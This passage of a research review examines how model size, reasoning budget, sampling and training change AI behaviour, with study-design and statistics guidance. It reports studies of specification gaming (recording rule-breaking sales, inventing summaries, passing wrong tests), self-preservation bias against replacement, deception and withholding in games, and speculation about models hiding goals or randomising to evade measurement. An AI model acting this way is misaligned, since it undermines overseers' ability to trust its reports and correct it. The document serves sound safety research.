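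A different selection rule can make the behavior worse but more consistent. The 101-attempt majority vote that raised the mining agent's over-collection from 60% to 98% also cut error-incoherence from 40% to 2%, because the agent then made the same mistake almost every time.

Shen and Yao found the same limitation in real models. They drew 20 answers per question and examined the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to concentrate on a single option, and on many questions every wrong answer was the same. Drawing more samples from the same model would only reinforce the wrong majority.

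Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is also impractical for most agents, because an agent's actions usually can't be undone. They expect other methods of error correction to have an effect similar to that of averaging.

### Larger models

To study parameter count, the researchers sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, and used the same groups for every model size. Larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and variance in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate across groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the questions that needed long reasoning. As the models grew, their errors therefore became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest.

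The trend on the hardest questions is weak. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, but not in Llama 3. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the “Hot Mess” abstract emphasizes the cases where larger models were less consistent. Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five question groups, and RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

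Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. Someone who saw only the ratio might think the larger model was more erratic, although it is more accurate and varies less from run to run. With yes-or-no behaviors, this problem is unavoidable on any single task, because error-incoherence is 1 − q, which rises whenever the rate q falls. A chart of error-incoherence should always come with separate charts of bias and variance.

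The choice of measure also explains why Shen and Yao's result seems to contradict the trend on hard questions. They found that wrong answers concentrate more on one option in larger models, but they looked only at questions where the majority was wrong, and only at how the wrong answers were distributed. A model that is right in 40% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest has fully concentrated errors by their measure and an error-incoherence of 40%, so larger models could easily score higher on both.

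The toy task gave a clearer trend. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

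RobertM replies that the small networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different objective. Similarly, a mining agent that always miscounts and takes twelve units has a consistent error, but it isn't acquisitive. Bias measures how consistently an agent misses the target and can't show whether it was aiming at something else.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the size results by noting that error-incoherence robustly increases with intelligence in two of the three settings. One is the toy task. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Results are mixed in the third setting, the only one that measures language models. Sohl-Dickstein also calls the overall relation with size complex, and the claim that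 larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors is well supported.

### From inconsistent errors to AI risk

The paper argues that if the errors of capable AI systems are mostly inconsistent, future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. It concludes that this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified training goals relatively more important.

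RobertM argues that the experiments don't support any such inference, and gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is at least 99.9%, but it could still pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would still be much safer than one with a large bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between runs and over time.

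If we read the second number as squared bias, it describes an agent that does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, or about a thousand times in a million runs. The ratio also doesn't show how the agent behaves in those runs. Error-incoherence would be 99.9% whether the agent caused the harm by accident or followed a careful plan to empty the mine from the first move to the last.

One of the paper's authors made much the same distinction in a reply to RobertM's post, separating consistency within a single transcript from what the paper measures, which the author proposed calling "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The authors later revised their blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

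The two sides also disagree about an AI system that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein says the framework would count such a system's failures as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That's true if the failures occur during the test. RobertM worries that the system would behave well while anyone was measuring it, so the test would record only its ordinary mistakes.

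A commenter who partly defended the paper argued that a competent agent with the wrong goal has little reason to vary its actions. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against such a goal, though the commenter called this evidence "extremely weak". Another commenter noted that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. To avoid detection, an agent might deliberately vary how it takes the spare ore, and so look inconsistent.

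The inference to risk also depends on which compute variable best represents future AI. Sohl-Dickstein bases the forecast mainly on task length, expecting more capable models to take on longer tasks and make less consistent errors on them. Longer tasks are also harder, but this matters less for a forecast because developers will probably increase length and difficulty together. They will also increase reasoning budgets and add ways to check and correct an agent's work, both of which may make errors more consistent. Separate curves for each variable can't show which effect will be larger. Researchers could test this more directly by running successive generations of models on the tasks people typically give them, at typical budgets, and tracking bias and variance separately.

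## Specification gaming, self-preservation and honesty as compute grows

The consistency of a model's errors depends on which kind of compute grows, and so do behaviors that matter more directly for safety. In tests published in 2026, larger reasoning budgets made models exploit loopholes slightly more often. In other tests from that year, more reasoning made models less protective of their own position and more likely to recommend honesty. These results come mostly from different models doing different tasks, so working out which of them really conflict takes some care.

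### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that make this easy. In one, a sales agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. Its only valid sale is worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by recording a sale that breaks the rules. In another, the agent has to summarize three articles, but one of the files is empty, and an invented summary will pass the automatic check. Two settings use programming problems, easy in one and hard in the other, where one of the tests can be passed only with a wrong answer. In the rest, the model can withhold a rating link from angry customers, hide an email that recommends a rival assistant, or pick a multiple-choice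 answer that is wrong or harmful but will score highly.

To study the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the second model was the first one after its developer trained it further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The further-trained model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170% of the starting rate, so a model that gamed in 10% of episodes before would do so in 13% to 27% afterward. The average increase was 301% on the three coding settings and 43% on the five others, possibly because much of this training uses coding problems.

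As in other comparisons of models before and after reasoning training, the second model in each pair probably also reasons for longer, so these pairs don't isolate the effect of training compute. The OLMo pair, which had the smallest increase (32%), comes closest to avoiding this problem because its starting model had already learned from examples to write out its reasoning. But OLMo's later training also included learning from pairs of better and worse answers, so we can't attribute even that increase to reinforcement learning alone.

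Skill is another confound. Before reinforcement learning, some models couldn't get far enough in the article task to game it. In the programming settings, an agent counts as gaming only if its code passes every test, so it usually has to solve the real problem as well as satisfy the wrong test. Suppose an agent satisfies the wrong test in 30% of the runs in which it can solve the real problem. If training raises its success on the real problem from 40% to 80%, its gaming rate rises from 12% to 24%, even though its inclination to cheat hasn't changed.

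The researchers also raised the assigned budget in six models, from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens for two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from "low" to "high" for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. All six gamed more on average at the larger budget, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six rising, so effort probably has a real effect on this set of tasks.

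However, every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models game less often, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more often. A different mix of settings could therefore reverse the average for some models. The sales figures also come from 100 runs of a single prompt, so they may not apply to other sales tasks.

The trend doesn't hold when reasoning is turned off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had their highest or joint-highest gaming rates in that condition, although extrapolating from the low and high budgets would predict the lowest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had noted beforehand that reasoning could help a model either reconsider an instinctive exploit or plan a deliberate one. Both effects may be present here, with a little reasoning enough for the model to reconsider and more reasoning giving it time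 to plan. The prompts for the programming and email settings still ask the model to reason in its visible answer, so turning reasoning off there removes only the separate reasoning stage. That change of mode may matter more than the number of tokens.

### Self-preservation

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested self-preservation through the advice models give rather than by asking them whether they want to survive. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing its AI system with one that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model advised on every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same benchmark scores. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed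 system when it plays that system, but recommends the replacement when it plays the replacement. A model that weighs the scores the same way in both roles gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets 25%.

This measure doesn't penalize caution, since a model may recommend the old system in both roles. Caution alone doesn't explain the advice of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which at medium effort recommended keeping the deployed system in 58% of scenarios when it played that system and in 4% when it played the candidate. When the researchers had it judge the scenarios as an outsider, its verdicts matched its advice as the candidate about 81% of the time, but its advice as the deployed system only about 51%, which is no better than chance.

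More reasoning made the model much less biased toward self-preservation, with a rate of 69.8% at low effort, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Model size made little difference. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 51.5%, about 3 points below the smaller model's 54.8%, and that gap is smaller than the 5.2-point standard deviation between the smaller model's runs. Two sizes are too few to establish that the curve is flat, but they don't show the rise with model size that Perez, Ringer and colleagues found in stated self-preservation in 2022.

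The study's other comparisons differ in how well they isolate compute. Turning reasoning off in Qwen3-8B, with the same weights, raised the rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 33.2% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct 76.6%, but those two models also had different post-training, and the Thinking model's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 28.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 66.2%, but these models differ in release as well as size, and rates can change a lot between releases. For example, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 20.3%, and its successor GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61.3%.

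A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but in about 24% of scenarios it argued against whichever system it was playing. In tests with real benchmark results, it often accepted replacement even by models with lower reported scores. The fall in gpt-oss-20b's rate could therefore reflect either more careful weighing of the scores or more deference.

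Longer reasoning could also give a model more chance to notice that it is being tested and change its behavior. Migliarini and colleagues checked this in two other models by suppressing the internal signal associated with that awareness. If the models had been hiding their bias, the self-preservation rate should have risen, but it didn't. This suggests that those two models weren't hiding it, though neither is the model with the clear effort trend.

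### Honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one.

The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Without reasoning, these models favored the honest option about 80% of the time. The researchers then told them to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Reasoning made the models more honest, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest in experiments when they have time to think.

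Gemini 3 Flash was also more honest with reasoning than without it, but its low, medium and high levels gave nearly the same result. The open models followed a sentence count in the prompt, while Gemini used a built-in setting, so comparing them changes both the model and the kind of budget. Most of the benefit may also come from the first few sentences of reasoning, which a test that starts at "low" would miss.

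Asking a model to reason sometimes made it favor honesty before it had generated any reasoning, so some of the improvement didn't depend on reasoning tokens. Comparing 1 sentence of reasoning with 64 is therefore better evidence about the effect of length than comparing reasoning with none. Models also tended to favor whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this bias. That explains part of the gain in honesty when the deceptive option came last, but honesty nearly always improved with the other order too.

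Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are unstable and that almost any disturbance moves the model back toward honesty. Rewording the dilemma, resampling the answer and adding noise to the network's internal activity all reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The content of the reasoning seemed to matter less. When another model read the reasoning without its conclusion, it predicted honest recommendations with 97% accuracy but deceptive ones with only 53%.

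The difference in reversals is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could appear even if deceptive answers weren't especially unstable. If a model were honest in 80% of runs on every dilemma, sampling again would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. The average would stay at 80%, so resampling couldn't explain why honesty rises with deliberation. The researchers got more direct evidence by blending the internal states behind pairs of answers. In Gemma 3 12B, blends of two honest states always kept the honest answer, but about one in six blends of two deceptive states lost the deceptive answer at some point between them. In Qwen3 4B, a difference appeared only after they added noise.

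### Deception and cooperation in games

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies deception through actions in a Minecraft version of the game Among Us. Two of the eight players are imposters, who try to kill the others without being seen and then lie about it in meetings. The other six win if they finish their tasks or vote out both imposters. In a small side experiment, the researchers raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort to high when it played as the imposter and changed nothing else. Its win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches.

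Only two of its five wins involved successful kills. The other three came when the match reached its time limit, which counts as a win for the imposters. At high effort, the agents kept delaying kills to avoid being seen, while the other players worked on their tasks.

The drop is too large to put down to chance, and GPT-5-mini had won 46% to 67% of its matches in each of the four agent configurations the researchers tried earlier. Still, this is one exploratory result with one model. The game also assigns the agent the role of a liar, so the result measures how well it deceives, not how willing it is to deceive. Extra reasoning made the agent more careful about witnesses, but that doesn't mean it became more honest.

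Evidence on cooperation comes from comparing different models, not from varying one model's compute. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the other copies. Sharing carried no penalty, and the copies were told to maximize the group's revenue. Across eight models, output had almost no correlation with capability, measured by Chatbot Arena rating (r = 0.16). But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

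o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from poor execution. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% and o3-mini 92%. In the condition meant to isolate cooperation, a program made all the requests and the models only had to share. The two models did about equally badly there, with o3 reaching 15% and o3-mini 17%.

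Even that result is hard to interpret for o3-mini, which had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. The automatic requests may have changed its behavior in some other way, perhaps because there were so many. The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for o3. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output.

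### The findings side by side

In the table, "better" means less gaming, less self-preservation or more honesty.

| Behavior measure | Compute variable | Models | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | training compute (reasoning training) | four open-weight pairs | worse | up by 32% to 170% of the starting rate |
| Specification gaming | assigned budget, low to high | six commercial models | slightly worse | error bars overlap for three |
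| Specification gaming | reasoning off to low budget | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | same or better | highest or joint-highest rate when off |
| Self-preservation rate | assigned budget, low to high | gpt-oss-20b | better | 69.8% to 37.9% |
| Self-preservation rate | reasoning off to on | Qwen3-8B | better | 85.6% to 41.6% |
| Self-preservation rate | parameter count | gpt-oss-20b and 120b | no clear change | 54.8% to 51.5% |
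| Honest recommendations | assigned budget, 1 to 64 sentences | six open-weight models | generally better | varies by model |
| Honest recommendations | assigned budget, low to high | Gemini 3 Flash | no clear change | negligible |
| Wins as a deceiver | assigned budget, raised to high | GPT-5-mini | less effective | 58% to 21% |
| Group output when sharing is free | capability score | eight models | no clear trend | correlation of 0.16 |

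### Why the results disagree

The choice of compute variable explains some of the disagreement. The clearest case is the gpt-oss family, where a single study using the same scenarios found that self-preservation fell 32 points with more reasoning effort but did not clearly change with model size. Someone forecasting from model size would therefore expect little change, while someone forecasting from reasoning budgets would expect a fall. Reasoning training and larger reasoning budgets both increased specification gaming, though by different amounts. That comparison also comes from a single study, but the researchers varied training in one set of models and budgets in another.

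The compute variable can't explain why larger budgets increased gaming but reduced self-preservation, because it is the same in both cases. The contrast appears only across studies, and the difference in models could account for it, since the gaming study varied effort in six commercial models and the self-preservation study in gpt-oss-20b. Models can respond in opposite ways, as Claude and o3 did in the sales setting. Gema and colleagues saw a similar split when they asked models about being turned off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it less often and o3 slightly more often. Running the eight gaming settings on gpt-oss-20b at its three effort levels would cheaply test whether the choice of model explains the contrast.

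Whether more reasoning makes a model behave better or worse may depend on the type of behavior as well as the model. With more reasoning, o3 gamed its tasks more often but also became slightly more accepting of being turned off. However, these two results come from separate studies with different prompts.

One possible reason is that the self-preservation and honesty tests recorded advice that had no consequences, while most of the gaming settings recorded actions. Longer reasoning may help a model find the answer people approve of when it gives advice, and find the loophole when it has a task to finish. Sun and colleagues' tests fit this pattern, since agents retrieved leaked fixes far more often at high effort. But Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being turned off got worse even though they led to no action, and Claude's actions in the sales setting improved. The distinction is a tendency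 at best, and none of these studies gave a model the same choice both as a question and as an action.

Task difficulty can't have produced the budget trends within these studies, because each study used the same tasks at every budget. It can still affect a trend's size or direction. Roth and colleagues found that models cheated more as games got harder. But the average gaming rate was higher on the easy programming problems than on the hard ones, probably because an agent has to solve the rest of the problem before the exploit helps. In the upgrade scenarios, models favored themselves most when the candidate was less than 2 points better, as it was in about half of them. With larger gaps, self-preservation would probably start lower, leaving less room for extra reasoning to reduce it.

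The studies agree most about the step from no reasoning to some. Claude's gaming stayed level or fell, Qwen3-8B's self-preservation rate halved, and both the open models and Gemini 3 Flash became more honest. Exceptions include the Llama model that stopped cooperating when Liu and colleagues had it reason in writing about a long history. Turning reasoning on also changes more than the amount of compute, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a larger budget. An experimenter who compared only "off" with "high" could report that reasoning reduces a behavior even if it gets worse at every step from "low" upward.

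## Designing a study around the chosen variable

Few of these studies varied two kinds of compute in the same models on the same tasks, so many of their disagreements remain unresolved. A new study can do better if its researchers decide what they want to learn before they choose what to vary.

| Question | Compute variable | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does deliberation change the behavior? | simulations or assigned reasoning budget | weights, tasks, prompts, tools, one sample per decision |
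| Does choosing among samples change it? | sampling breadth, with a stated selection rule | weights, temperature, reasoning budget, grader |
| Does further training change it? | checkpoints of one training run | network size, reasoning budget, harness |
| How will future models behave? | successive models of one family, at the budgets people use | tasks and scoring |

### When "the effect of compute" has no single answer

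Researchers often want a more general answer than these designs can give, such as what more compute does to an agent. Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar question. Many observational studies estimate how much obesity raises mortality. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) objects that these studies don't specify how people would change their weight. Different methods may lead to different mortality even at the same resulting body mass index, so "the effect of obesity" may have no single value.

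The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this with Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. The effect of a 20-kilogram gain therefore depends on how he gains it. Taking a weight-loss pill doesn't raise this problem, because it is a specific action.

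Like weight gain, an increase in compute can come about in several ways, which may have different effects. An operator who gives the mining agent ten times as many FLOP per decision could have it reason for longer or take a majority vote over ten plans. Suppose longer reasoning raises over-collection by 6 percentage points and voting lowers it by 4. We can still define an average effect. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) summarizes theory under which a comparison of high and low exposure estimates an average over the methods people actually used, provided that the groups don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome. The average effect is a rise of 3 points if 70% of operators spend the compute on reasoning and 30% on voting, and a fall of 1 point if those shares are reversed, so it doesn't help an operator choose between the methods.

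In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?* (2018), Pearl argues that a variable can have a well-defined effect regardless of what changes it. Nobody can change a tire's pressure without changing its temperature, its volume or the amount of air in it, but pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is. This argument is weaker for total FLOP. The ride depends on the pressure itself, whereas an agent's choices depend on its weights, the text it has generated and the results of its search, not on the total amount of arithmetic used to produce them.

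Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that the demand to define an exposure precisely never ends. Exercise can mean running or boxing, and running can mean a sprint of 100 or 200 meters. They add that lowering blood pressure is generally beneficial whichever drug does it. The same difficulty arises with reasoning tokens, which an experimenter can add with an effort level, a prompt or forced continuation. Hernán and Robins accept that complete precision is impossible, but think researchers only need to specify an exposure until experts agree that the remaining differences don't matter, such as whether a runner circles the park clockwise. With AI agents, researchers can test whether such differences matter by lengthening the reasoning in two ways and comparing the behavior.

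A vague exposure can be useful for prediction. *Causal Inference* notes that obesity identifies people at high risk of death whether or not it causes the deaths, much as carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer. A regulator could use total compute to decide which agents to inspect first. But a cap on total FLOP might not reduce over-collection, just as confiscating lighters wouldn't prevent cancer. The prediction could also fail if operators switched from longer reasoning to voting.

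### Three model sizes by three effort levels

To test whether larger models respond differently to more reasoning, a researcher can use a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of model size and reasoning effort. Three model sizes and three effort levels make nine cells. The models are trained on equal data with the same recipe, and every cell uses the same tasks, tools, prompts and selection rule. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends declaring the budget levels in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the levels that give the most striking curve.

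*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger design of this kind to measure capability. It ran six models on five benchmarks with two kinds of feedback, five times per task, always with the same basic harness.

Crossing the variables can reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one variable depends on the level of the other. Suppose the nine over-collection rates are as follows.

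| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium model | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Large model | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Going from low to high effort raises the rate by 15 points in the large model and doesn't change it in the small one, so the interaction between these extremes is 15 points. A researcher who varied effort only in the small model would conclude that effort doesn't matter, and one who compared the three sizes only at low effort would conclude the same about size. If the interaction were zero, the two effects would add up, and separate curves for size and effort would be enough.

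Whether effort and model interact can depend on the scale used to measure the change in rate. If effort raises one model's rate from 5% to 10% and another's from 20% to 40%, both rates double, but the increases are 5 and 20 percentage points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Percentage points are usually better for estimating how many incidents a change would cause.

The effect of an instruction can also depend on reasoning effort. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a profit mandate increased o4-mini's rate of permissive decisions by about 20 points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. A test at default effort alone would have suggested that the mandate was equally harmful at every effort level. The result is preliminary because the experiment had only ten trials per cell.

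### How many episodes

To compare rates p₁ and p₂ in two cells, the number of independent episodes needed in each is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where there is no difference. The constant 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 435, or 3,915 episodes for all nine cells.

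This is enough for one planned comparison between two cells. Nine cells form 36 pairs, and a researcher who tested all of them would expect about two false alarms even if compute had no effect. The researcher could instead average over model sizes and compare low effort with high, using 1,305 episodes at each level. That comparison could detect a rise from 5% to about 7.7%.

Interactions take more data to detect because they are differences between differences, so their estimates combine the noise of four cells. If three of the corner cells have a rate of 5% and the fourth has a rate of 10%, detecting the 5-point interaction takes about 730 episodes per cell, or 6,570 in all. A study with 435 episodes per cell could easily miss it, so failing to find an interaction would be weak evidence that the effects of size and effort are separate.

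### Repeated runs and independent tasks

The formula counts independent episodes, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. If a particular mining town has an unusually tempting pile of ore, the agent may over-collect there in nearly every run. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes they are worth.

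If a researcher runs 29 towns 15 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 8, so the 435 episodes are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Running the same towns more times would hardly help, because each town can count for at most 1/ρ = 2 independent episodes.

High correlations are common in other tests of language models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study planned without this correction. Its 468 comparisons per model came from 13 runs of each of 36 tasks, and the design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, so they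 were equivalent to only 38 to 195 independent comparisons. The paper concludes that only more tasks would have increased its power. Behavior tests may have lower correlations, so it's worth running a pilot to measure ρ before deciding how many towns to build.

Using the same towns in every cell recovers some of the lost precision, because a town with tempting ore then affects both sides of a comparison. If outcomes in two cells correlate at 0.5 across towns, detecting the rise from 5% to 10% takes about 230 towns with one run per cell, instead of 435.

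The analysis also has to account for the grouping of runs by task. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran fifteen tasks five times in each of three conditions and used a *cluster bootstrap*. This method draws fifteen tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each and recalculates the difference between conditions. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Intervals calculated as if every attempt were independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower, which made the results look more precise than they were. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides formulas for the same purpose. According to the documentation for *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such calculations, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers typically report.

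### Checks before interpreting the curve

A flat behavior curve is little evidence that compute has no effect if the agent's compute never changed. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models solving arithmetic problems wrote almost equally long reasoning at every effort level, and concluded that the effort setting works mostly as an upper limit. Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with other models on longer tasks, so researchers need to measure how long the reasoning actually is for their own models and tasks.

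Average reasoning length can also mislead. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, answering forced-choice questions, didn't reason at all at the two lowest effort levels and reasoned on 21.8% of prompts at the highest. The effort setting mainly changed how often the model reasoned. In another part of the study, with Korean prompts and reasoning explicitly switched on, the same model reasoned on 68.3% of prompts. If reasoning raised over-collection by 10 points whenever it happened, and the effort setting had no other effect, maximum effort would raise the overall rate by 2.2 points in the first setup and 6.8 in the second. A study should therefore report the share of runs with any reasoning separately from the length of the reasoning in those runs.

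The agent must also be able to perform the behavior at every level of compute. A simple control is to tell it to take as much ore as it can. Dividing the rate in the main experiment by the rate in this control gives a rough measure of the agent's inclination, separate from its skill.

Longer episodes give the agent more chances to over-collect, so the study should report the rate of over-collection per move as well as per episode. A mining agent will also look restrained if it keeps waiting for a safer moment, as the imposters in Ahn and colleagues' game did at high effort, and the episode ends before it acts. It therefore helps to record when each act happened and how each episode ended. In one condition of McFadyen and colleagues' terminal tasks, 34% of runs ended because the agent ran out of tokens, compared with 8% or fewer on the four other benchmarks.

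Finally, the researcher should plot the results again with another unit on the horizontal axis, such as total tokens, price or elapsed time. McFadyen and colleagues converted other limits into tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used on reaching each limit. A limit of 250 turns on one software benchmark came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on the terminal tasks came to about 7.3 million. If over-collection rises with one unit but falls with another, the researcher should report both curves and not claim a general effect of compute.

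### Testing for thresholds and reversals

Fitting a straight line can miss a large effect. If an agent over-collects in 10% of episodes without reasoning, 4% at low effort and 10% at high effort, the fitted line is flat. The two Claude models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested without reasoning showed roughly this pattern on average.

To look for a reversal, the researcher can treat each level as a separate category and estimate the change between neighboring levels. A claim of reversal needs good evidence of both the fall and the rise. A significant curvature term in a regression isn't enough, because a curve that rises and then levels off also produces one. With 80% power for each step, the chance of detecting both could be as low as 60%. Planning for 90% power per step raises that minimum to 80%.

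Finding a threshold takes more than three budget levels. The researcher could start with budgets of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, find the largest jump, and then test several budgets inside that interval. The follow-up should use new tasks, because the largest of several noisy jumps usually looks bigger than it is. Plotting each town separately also helps, because averaging across towns can smooth out abrupt switches that happen at different budgets.

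The top of the range needs attention too, since a behavior may still be changing there. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget as

slope = [y(max) − y(max/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score. They treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak growth. If over-collection goes from 12% at 32,000 tokens to 13.5% at 64,000, the slope is about 5 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is apparently still rising. But with 435 independent episodes at each budget, the 1.5-point difference has a margin of about 4.4 points, and the true curve could be flat or much steeper. McFadyen and colleagues could work with small differences because they read the scores for smaller budgets from the same long runs. That is riskier for behavior, which can depend on the budget the agent expects to have.

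### What to report

Other researchers can convert a result to their own units only if the study reports the quantities separately. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit that found almost no information about inference costs in well-known agent-benchmark papers. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* proposes listing model calls, GPU time, external tools and expert attention separately, since none can directly substitute for another.

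Results depend on how compute is allocated as well as on the total. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that a single run using the whole token budget succeeded on 41.7% of questions. When ten runs shared the same budget, at least one succeeded on 60.6%. On a set of hard math problems, the same change raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore calls for researchers to specify the full procedure, including how the search works, when it stops, how the system chooses an answer and how often it calls a judge.

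For a behavior study, a useful report would include:

- the exact model version, with total and active parameters and training tokens where the developer discloses them
- the setting and prompt wording for each assigned budget, and the highest budget available to users
- the number of samples, the temperature, the selection rule and any tokens that a grader used
- for every episode, the task, the number of model calls, the input, reasoning and output tokens, the tool use, the elapsed time and how the episode ended
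- the behavior in every episode, including those that a selection rule rejected
- prices, with their date

If a study publishes one row of data per episode, readers can recalculate the horizontal axis in FLOP, tokens or dollars and check how much repeated runs varied.

In *The Inference Gap* (2026), Caparelli Piochi proposes making some of this a regulatory requirement. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call, test dangerous capabilities at the maximum budget in deployment, and log full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. Testing at the maximum makes sense for capability, but behavior can be worse at a lower budget, so regulators would need results from several budgets. A declared limit per call also doesn't limit the total reasoning across calls. McFadyen and colleagues recommend more broadly that evaluators report results over a range of budgets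 and compare generations of models at matched budgets within a large shared range.

Even a complete compute record doesn't show whether the test measures the right behavior. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and strategic deception in systems available up to mid-2025. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would apply outside the laboratory. No study scored high on applying outside the laboratory. The review's verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

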